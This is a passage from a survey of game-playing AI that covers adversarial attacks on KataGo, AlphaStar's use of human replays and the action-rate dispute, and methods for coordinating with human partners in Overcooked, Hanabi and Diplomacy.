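A new adversary, trained the same way against the repaired program, found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

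This adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Idealised self-play converges to an unbeatable equilibrium, but KataGo's self-play had evidently stopped well short of one.

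People can also use the ring. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained on. Those rates are low, but a player as weak as the adversary should win none. Wu, quoted in Scientific American, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst case.

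### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that already contained such a ring. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. The second defence was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other, and the third was a change of network.

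| Defence | Simulations per move | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with newer attacks added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network, trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used rings, which differed in size, shape and the stones inside them. A person who has understood one ring can handle the others, but a network that had learned to defend against one often lost to the next. Another adversary used a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games but worked less well against deeper search.

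The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary, trained from an early starting point, beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests do not show how well later versions resist attack. At the end of 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed ladders and adversarial opponents as known problems of self-taught programs.

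### Why self-play misses the ring

In self-play, both sides rely on the same evaluation. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, neither copy will try to capture it, because its search predicts that the attempt will fail. The games then never produce the result that would correct the rating. An outside opponent that learns only from wins and losses against KataGo doesn't rely on this evaluation, so it can discover the capture.

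Wu instead proposed that the cause was the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board. Such a network may learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which could fail on large rings. For instance, a method that adds up free points from stone to stone would count the same points repeatedly as it went around the ring.

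Tseng and colleagues tested a transformer to separate these explanations, since a transformer lets every point exchange information directly with every other. It lost too, so they consider self-play a likely remaining cause. They reach this conclusion by elimination and do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would cope.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) gives partial evidence that self-play is not the only cause of vulnerability to the ring attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players, then had them play the ring adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings, all of which already contained a ring. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers in 23.91%.

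Human-trained networks can therefore share the weakness. The difference between the two networks suggests that design matters too, although the adversary had trained only against KataGo. Tseng's transformer also did well against an adversary trained against KataGo, losing 2.5% of games at 512 simulations per move, but a specially trained adversary later beat it.

Ju and colleagues did not include a self-taught network of the same size, so their results don't show whether training on human games reduces the weakness or makes it worse. The rings were already on the board, so nobody knows how easily the adversary could lure a human-trained network into building one. Neither team tested KataGo's separate network for imitating human players.

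A shortage of examples would explain why both kinds of training failed. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the research team's summary, notes that such positions rarely occur in human games. A person can work out from the rule of capture that a ring is in danger, but a clone learns only from the moves people made, and few of those were made in such positions.

Human games may have a similar gap for ladders, because strong players seldom play out a ladder they can see will fail. Ju and colleagues trained a small extra output on each finished network to predict whether the group under attack would escape. Half the test positions were escapes, and an undecided answer counted as wrong. The human-trained convolutional network was right 59% of the time and the mixed one 80%.

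### What people learned from self-taught programs

TD-Gammon had changed how experts opened a game of backgammon, and Go programs later changed professional play on a larger scale. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the study used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of professional moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared.

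Players also made more moves not found in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better play. The timing suggests that the programs caused these changes, but the historical record has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs. The measure of play quality also favours moves that resemble a program's. That is reasonable for most positions, because such programs beat every professional under normal conditions, but not for positions with rings.

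Go professionals had to work out for themselves why the programs' moves were good. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to people. They looked in the network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines it had searched. They kept a pattern only if a second network could learn it from example positions and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

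Four chess grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same types. All four did better the second time. The test counted AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer, so it measured whether the grandmasters could predict the program's play in unfamiliar positions, not whether they won more games. Only four players took part, and practice at this sort of puzzle may account for part of the gain.

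## StarCraft: what human replays add and what habits they carry (2019)

AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier Go program without any human games. By contrast, AlphaStar, the program DeepMind built two years later for the video game StarCraft II, reached the top league with the help of replays of human games, and versions trained without them barely learned to play.

In StarCraft II, two players build economies to fund a war against each other. Each chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Workers gather resources, which pay for buildings, fighting units and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both players act at the same time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that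 a typical game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with some 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

### Why self-play explores StarCraft badly

One StarCraft strategy uses the Banshee, an aircraft that can turn invisible and raid an opponent's base. According to *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the program's developers, the player has to scout the opponent's defences, put up a series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research its cloak, and then attack, hide and retreat at the right moments. A player who leaves out any of these steps does worse than one who never tries the strategy.

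This is a serious problem for a program that gets a reward only at the end of the game. A real StarCraft strategy involves thousands of steps, but suppose one needs only five decisions and an untrained policy makes each of them 10% of the time, independently. The policy then makes all five in one game out of 100,000. Much more often, it makes two or three of them, wastes resources and loses. Training then makes those decisions less probable, so the strategy becomes rarer before it has ever worked.

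Human replays help because they contain plans whose steps players have already put together. If 3% of recorded players use Banshees, a policy that imitates them well starts on that plan in about 3% of its games. It also tends to carry the plan through, because AlphaStar's network keeps information about its observations and actions since the start of the game.

### Three uses of human replays

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players. Vinyals and colleagues trained it on 971,000 replays (complete game recordings) from players in the top 22%, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players near the very top. The resulting weights became the starting point for reinforcement learning through self-play.

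The second use of the clone was as a reference throughout reinforcement learning. Training included a *KL penalty*, which grew as AlphaStar's action probabilities moved away from the clone's. A fixed clone used in this way is called an *anchor policy*. The penalty makes AlphaStar less likely to abandon a human strategy merely because its first attempts at it lost.

The third use of human data relied on z, the paper's name for a summary of one player's strategy in one human game. It lists the first 20 units and buildings in the order the player made them, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In some training games, AlphaStar received a z drawn from the human data and earned extra reward for following it. One part of this reward depended on how many changes would turn AlphaStar's build order into the human one, and the other on how many items appeared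 in only one of the two games. Each part was active with a probability of 25%.

When z comes from a game in which the player built Banshees, AlphaStar gets some reward for building them even if it loses, so it keeps practising with them. In its matches against people, AlphaStar received no z and chose its own strategy.

To measure the effect of the human data, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar with different amounts of it and rated them against a fixed set of test opponents.

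| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Clone only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0, StarCraft II's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418, and its "elite" one scores 603. The version without human data was therefore weaker than the easiest built-in opponent in the comparison.

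Training the clone further for reward gained only 84 points over the original clone, and adding the penalty gained another 380. This suggests that a human starting point is of limited use if the program is free to drift away from it, probably because the program forgets strategies it cannot yet use well. However, the sizes of these gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts, and they did not report a version with z but no penalty.

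The experiments also used a simplified setup, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, fewer kinds of training opponents and 10 billion training steps. At the processing speed given in the paper, the full 44-day training comes to about 190 billion steps per agent, so a version without human data might have improved with more time. David Silver, who led the project with Oriol Vinyals, said in January 2019 that an early version had learned basic strategies through self-play alone and beaten the built-in opponents. The ablation is strong evidence that human data made learning much faster, but it can't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn without it.

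### From clone to Grandmaster

In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019), Alex Irpan recalls that he didn't expect imitation to work at all in a game as long as StarCraft, because of the theorem that copying errors can grow with the square of the game's length. Yet the clone in the first version of AlphaStar played at about the level of Gold, a middling league. The later clone reached an average rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, the official game server, above 84% of players. The 2024 revision of the theory makes these results less surprising, since StarCraft rewards only the final result.

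Still, the clone was much weaker than the people it copied last. Those 16,000 winning games came from players rated above 6,200, about 2,500 points higher than the clone.

Reinforcement learning closed most of that gap, but ordinary self-play has another weakness in StarCraft. Strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program may learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat an older one. Vinyals and colleagues dealt with this by training a *league* of agents:

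- Three main agents, one for each race, played against themselves and against saved copies of all the league's agents, meeting the copies that beat them more often.
- Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, much as the Go adversary trained to beat KataGo. The main agents then had to learn to defend against them.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

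The league reset its main exploiters to the human-trained weights each time it saved a copy of them, so human play was also the starting point for each new search for weaknesses. In the simplified setup, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,824 Elo. Without exploiters, plain self-play reached 1,519 Elo, close to the 1,540 of mixed training, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for mixed training.

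After 44 days of training, the final agents were rated 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. This put them above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. They played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

Although it learned from human data, the program did not play in an especially human way. DeepMind's October announcement of this version, *AlphaStar* (2019), quotes the professional player Diego Schwimer as saying that the program's strategies and style were entirely its own. The penalty seems to have kept human strategies available during training without confining the program to them.

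### The dispute over needless clicking

AlphaStar's first public success came earlier, under looser rules. In December 2018 a preliminary version played two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and beat each of them 5–0. It played on a single map and only as Protoss, which was not TLO's usual race. It could also see everything visible to its units at once, whereas people must move a camera around the map.

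DeepMind's January announcement of these matches, *AlphaStar* (2019), argued that the program had won through better decisions rather than speed. The program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind attributed this low rate partly to the program having started by imitating human players.

Average action rates are misleading here because people make many clicks that do nothing. They repeat an order they have just given, or switch between groups of units to keep their fingers warm. Players call this spam clicking. DeepMind later added a note that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

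Aleksi Pietikäinen argued in January 2019 that imitation was itself the source of the problem. As Boing Boing summarised the argument, it has four steps:

1. AlphaStar learned spam clicking from the human replays and could not unlearn it.
2. Under a strict speed limit, the useless clicks used up much of its allowance.
3. DeepMind therefore loosened the limit.
4. AlphaStar then learned to spend the larger allowance on useful commands in battle, at speeds no person could match.

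There is good evidence that AlphaStar acted in superhuman bursts. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined replays of the MaNa match and of 15 games between professionals. In the second game of the match, MaNa peaked at a rate of 615 actions per minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between workers and a building, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat.

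Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450 after excluding needless clicks and orders to buildings. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concludes that speed probably decided the matches, but warns that useful commands are hard to separate from useless ones. What counted as combat was also judged by eye.

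The first step of Pietikäinen's argument also has some support. Vinyals said in January 2019 that the agents often spammed commands, such as repeated orders to move, and attributed this to imitation. A KL penalty would help preserve the habit, because an agent that dropped harmless human clicks would be penalised for moving away from the human policy and would gain almost nothing.

The link between the copied clicks and the looser limit is only a suspicion of Pietikäinen's. Vinyals said that the limits, which allowed 600 actions per minute over five seconds and 300 over a full minute, came from human statistics. If he is right, a simpler explanation for the bursts is that human totals include spam, so a limit based on them allows a program more useful actions than any person manages, and reinforcement learning will train the program to use them. This could happen even if the program had never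 copied a needless click.

Vinyals also said that early agents trained with very low limits did not control individual units in battle at all. This fits Pietikäinen's account, but a very low limit might also stop an agent without the habit from controlling individual units.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train one clone on the original replays and another on replays with every command that had no effect removed. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning under the same strict action limit. If copying these useless clicks was using up the limit, the agent trained on the cleaned replays should fight much better than the other.

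### Stricter limits in October

The version of AlphaStar that played on Battle.net had to use a camera and could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. Moving the camera counted towards this limit, but one action could combine choosing units, giving an order and picking a target, which the game's own counter may count as three. Scientific American reported that DeepMind had restricted the program after critics called the earlier matches unfair.

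The paper compares the agents with human players by effective actions per minute, a count made by the game itself.

| Race | Average, AlphaStar / humans | 99.9th percentile, AlphaStar / humans | Maximum, AlphaStar / humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 | 571 / 873 |
| Protoss | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 | 587 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 | 823 / 4,166 |

AlphaStar's averages were slightly higher than the human ones, but its peaks were much lower. The human peaks need to be interpreted with some caution because, as Korzekwa notes, a player can issue dozens of identical production orders by holding down a key, which is far easier than giving dozens of precise commands in a battle.

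In the simplified setup, Vinyals and colleagues also varied the limit on the agent's speed. Halving the limit lowered the agent's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while cutting it to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419. Removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392. They suggest that an agent with unlimited speed may spend its training perfecting battle control instead of learning varied strategies.

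These results show that the October agent did not need a generous action limit. They are weaker evidence about Pietikäinen's explanation of the January version. The new limit counted only non-duplicate actions, so repeated clicks may have counted little or not at all towards it.

They also do not show that AlphaStar would still have won its December matches under the new rules. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating at 6,334, slightly above the final Protoss agent's 6,275, although TLO had played the December match with an unfamiliar race.

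Some human habits were also useful. AlphaStar's interface let it select any set of units anywhere on the map, which people can do only clumsily. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agent did not seem to exploit this ability, and they credit the influence of human play.

### What took the place of human data elsewhere

OpenAI Five shows that a program can master a long, complicated video game without imitating human players. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and reached champion level in 2019, beating a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, note that it used a dense, hand-designed reward but no human demonstrations.

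A dense reward gives credit for progress during the game as well as for winning, so even a half-learned strategy gets some credit, as it did with z in AlphaStar. AlphaStar's intermediate goals came from recorded games, while OpenAI Five's came from its designers' understanding of Dota. Choi lists other ways the designers helped: scripted actions, simplified rules, and ten months of training during which engineers repeatedly altered the program and resumed from where it had stopped. OpenAI Five therefore doesn't show that self-play with only a win-or-loss reward would have been enough.

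Stratego programs come closer to that. In this board game, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent, then tries to capture the enemy flag. DeepMind's program DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned only through self-play and does not search. DeepMind (2022) reports that it reached the top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site. It won 84% of its games against expert players there, according to *Stratego Master*, a summary of the work.

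DeepNash also had a reference policy that restrained it during training, but this policy came from its own earlier weights. Its developers trained it against the reference, replaced the reference with the newest version, and repeated the process until the weights stopped changing. The reference could keep DeepNash from going in circles as it learned to beat its own latest strategy, as the league did for AlphaStar, but unlike human replays, it could not introduce a strategy the program had never found.

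A later Stratego program, Ataraxos, also learned from scratch. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained it through self-play and added search during matches, as they describe in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025), since retitled *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Early in training, they restrained the policy strongly and made large updates. They then relaxed the restraint and made smaller updates. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

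A policy probably needs less help with discovery in Stratego than in StarCraft, because Stratego players move one piece per turn and even a clumsy player will sometimes capture something useful.

Generals.io, a real-time game on a grid, is closer to StarCraft. Players expand their territory, build armies under a similar fog, and try to capture the opponent's base, called a general. An earlier program by Straka and Schmid cloned expert replays, used a shaped reward and trained against a population of opponents. It reached the top 25 on the public ranking. The 2026 program used none of these methods, and its only reward was +1 or −1 at the end of each game. It ranked first for ten consecutive weeks and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also had a much faster simulator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping human data.

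Even here, training on the full game from the start did not work, because a random policy almost never found the enemy general. Straka and colleagues began with the two generals only 2 to 6 steps apart, so that random play often ended in a capture. Once the program won at least 60% of its games against an opponent making random moves, they moved the generals further apart. After five stages, the generals were as far apart as in the real game.

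The easier starting positions gave the program early wins to learn from, without showing it how people play. In Generals.io, however, a player has at most 4,761 choices per turn and can attack without first completing a long series of buildings and research. Moving two StarCraft bases closer together would make it easier for each side to find the other, but the program would still have to discover how to build and use a Banshee.

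## Why self-taught players fail with human partners (2019 to 2025)

The self-taught programs for Go, Stratego and Generals.io all played against people. Cooperating with people is a different problem, like that of the two drivers on a narrow road, who score 1 only if they both choose the same side.

Suppose one network controls both drivers and starts out choosing left 51% of the time. Paired with its copy, it scores 0.51 on average when it goes left and 0.49 when it goes right, so training makes left slightly more probable. That widens the gap, and before long the network always goes left and gets a perfect score. A network that starts at 49% ends up always going right, also with a perfect score. But two networks from separate training runs choose the same side only half the time, so they score 0.5 on average, the same as two untrained networks picking sides at random.

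This can't happen between equilibrium policies in a two-player zero-sum game. Each side gets the same average result in every equilibrium of such a game, and still gets it when the two players follow different equilibria, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds.

Mistakes also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of each. In the competitive game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent gets at least 3 points, and 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the program plans for a perfect partner and a joint reward of 8, but gets the worst possible outcome, 1, if the partner goes the wrong way.

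### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points, which they share. The researchers built five small kitchens and recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each.

They trained one clone on half of these games for use in training agents, and another on the other half to stand in for a human partner in tests. They also trained a *best response* to the first clone, meaning an agent trained by reinforcement learning with that clone as its fixed partner. A best response learns which moves earn the most points with someone who plays as the clone does, rather than copying people's moves.

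Self-play agents scored far lower with the simulated human than with copies of themselves, and they struggled even to match the clone. The best response did better than both. Agents trained in a population of three learners that practised with one another failed in much the same way as the self-play agents.

Sixty people then each played with a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or the best-response agent. The best-response agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two kitchens. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers excluded 41 games, many of them with players who had mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

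The study did not pair any clones with people. Carroll and colleagues infer that the best response would outscore a clone with human partners too, because in some kitchens people scored more with the best response than with each other, and clones rarely play better than the people they copy.

The self-play agents' failures were much like the road example. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on both cooks circling in a particular direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. People learned to work around these habits but the simulated human couldn't, which may be why self-play did less badly with real partners than with the simulated one.

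How well a best response plays depends on the clone it trains with. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, trained agents to cook in many different kitchens with limited human data. When paired with simulated humans, agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents. The clones improved greatly when their networks started from the weights of a self-play agent and then trained on the human games. These networks could already cook, so they only had to learn from the scarce recordings how people depart from good play. Agents trained with these clones did best.

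### Hanabi and private codes

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five piles, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5, for a perfect score of 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and gets one back for each discard. Three wrong plays end the game. Some studies then count the score as zero and others let the team keep its points, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

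A player can use a hint to convey more than its literal content. Two copies of a network can settle on any code, such as "hinting red means play the second card", an example from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). A partner from another training run won't have learned the code. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues found an agent that hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

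Hu and Lerer's team proposed *other-play* to prevent such codes. It requires a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping the colours is one. During training, each copy sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so a code that depends on red in particular stops working. Instead of the score J(π, π) that a policy gets with its copy, training maximises

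$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi, \phi(\pi))$$

where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling and φ(π) is the same policy after that relabelling.

A game with ten levers shows the effect most simply. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but two strangers choosing among those nine would match only once in nine tries, for an average score of 0.11. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that can't be relabelled as another without changing the game.

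The team trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods and paired them up. In two of the methods, the network was also trained to predict whether each of its own cards was playable.

| Training | Average score with own copy | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
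| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column barely changes, so an agent's score with its own copy does not predict how well it will play with an unfamiliar partner. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had found that separately trained agents scored only slightly above zero when paired with each other.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with other-play and 9.15 with self-play. These averages include the points from games in which they made three wrong plays. Other-play did better on 15 of the 20 decks. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives scores of about 15 for the best rule-based programs playing with people and 17 for pairs of people on one Hanabi website.

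The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but it scored less than half of that with people. Even agents that play well with separately trained copies may therefore not play well with human partners.

Other-play also has limits. In the road example, left and right are perfectly symmetrical, so other-play has no basis for choosing between them and still scores 0.5. In Hanabi, it removes codes tied to particular colours but can leave codes that treat all colours alike. For example, one trained agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

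### A partner people did not want

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked people what they thought of the other-play agent. The 29 participants each played three games with it and three with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules based on common human conventions. They did not know which partner was which.

Scores did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot to the other-play agent. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Experienced players disliked the other-play agent far more than novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

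Three participants reached 24 points with the other-play agent, the highest score anyone got with it. One of them totalled 70 points over three games with it and 35 with SmartBot. All three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference in score, but these results are hard to explain if people simply prefer the partner they score higher with.

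A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), ran games with 241 people and also found that the score was a poor guide to which agents people preferred. The variety of an agent's actions and its ability to play with other programs were better predictors.

### Other ways to do without human data

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that other-play needs someone to supply the symmetries, and that finding them automatically is computationally hard. They instead use a hierarchy of policies, each trained to play well with the one a level below. Hu and Lerer's team had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results, including with a simulated human partner, by training all the levels at the same time.

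*Off-belief learning* removes private codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. At the first level, the agent interprets those actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint that a card is red then means only that the card is red. This literal play is safe with strangers but limited, and *Off-Belief Learning* reports that the agent often runs short of hint tokens. At the next level, the agent interprets past actions as if a first-level player had chosen them. Such a player hints at some cards more than others, so a hint carries extra information. Conventions thus build up from the literal meaning of hints, and separate training runs should arrive at similar ones. The highest-level agent used colour and number hints much as a clone of human play did. The study with 241 people included agents from levels 1, 2 and 4.

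*Fictitious Co-Play* trains many self-play agents, saves copies of each at several stages, and then trains one new agent to play well with the whole collection. The half-trained copies stand in for less skilful partners. Strouse and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2021, reported good results with human partners in Overcooked.

Fictitious Co-Play's weakness is that its training partners are all trained to maximise the same score, so none has a preference that lowers it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook tomato soup although onion soup earns more. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores the tomatoes and adds onions, which makes a worthless mixture.

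A related method, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains partners with deliberately different conventions and one agent to work with all of them. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to outscore an expert human partner, though narrowly (p = 0.045). The ring has few conventions to cover, since players mainly have to agree on which way round to go.

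### How much human data helps in Hanabi

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, started instead from about 240,000 human games. They trained a clone of human play, a best response to that clone, and piKL3, an agent that adds search and stays closer to human play. Fifty-six people of varying skill then played once with each agent and once with a human expert, without meeting beforehand. Participants averaged 17.18 points with piKL3, 16.73 with the best response and 14.54 with the human expert.

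Both agents worked better with this mixed group than experts did, although each expert had played for more than 500 hours. Participants who were experts themselves did better with another expert, averaging 23.14, compared with 19.29 with piKL3 and 16.93 with the best response. Experts share a few well-known conventions, which were probably rare in the training games.

The clone scored 19.72 with a copy of itself, but the best response scored 23.19 with the clone. The researchers suspect that training against the clone had taught the best response to exploit peculiarities that real people don't share.

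Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a common test to compare all these approaches. They built simulated human partners by cloning the play in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then trained the clones further through self-play with a penalty for moving away from the cloned behaviour. They keep these partners on their own server and give entrants only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games to learn from. A team that makes three wrong plays in a game scores zero for it.

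| Method | Human games used | Two-player score | Three-player score | Average loss on human moves (two-player) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Small set | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Clone, then self-play with a penalty | Small set | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
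| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 | Not tested |
| Clone | Small set | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |

Predicting what a person would do is a different skill from being useful to that person. The clone predicts human moves best but is by far the worst partner, with a median score of zero. It has so few games to learn from that it makes too many mistakes, and three wrong plays are enough to lose all the points. The best response predicts human moves very badly but plays well with the simulated humans.

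Off-belief learning won the two-player test without any human games, but the entrants had little human data. A best response to a clone trained on the full collection scored 22.59, about the same as the simulated humans scored with each other (22.76). That agent had an advantage because it learned from the same games as its test partners, but its score still suggests that, with enough data, learning from human games is a good way to learn human conventions.

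DeepSeek-R1 is a general language model from early 2025 with no special training in Hanabi, and it played only 100 games, so its scores are weak evidence about later models. A description of the players' conventions raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91. The bigger limitation is that the test included no games with real people. The simulated partners all learned from a community that follows one family of conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that these partners must ultimately be checked against games with people.

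### Diplomacy

Diplomacy mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players, each representing a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone writes orders in secret, and all orders take effect at the same time. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring area, or support another unit's move or defence. One unit can't normally dislodge another of equal strength, so an attack needs support, often from another player's unit. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk to each other.

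A Diplomacy player can control up to 17 units, each with about 26 possible orders, so a turn can offer more than 10²⁰ combinations. Earlier programs relied on human games to find sensible combinations. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, which learns without human games. One network proposes orders and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders, then tries small changes to the best ones, such as new orders for a few neighbouring units. It keeps any change that does better, and trains the first network to propose the orders in the equilibrium.

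DORA's first test was a popular two-player variant, France against Austria. Five top players, including the one ranked first on webDiplomacy, played 26 games against it. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall score was 78%.

DORA was still far from an unbeatable equilibrium. An opponent trained to beat it won 90.5% of games, much as the adversary in Go beat KataGo. But the top human players didn't find such a weakness, even though they could practise against DORA as much as they liked.

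The results were different in the seven-player game. The researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. If all seven play equally well, each scores 1/7, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, combines a clone of human play with search. The human-started agent began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
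|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
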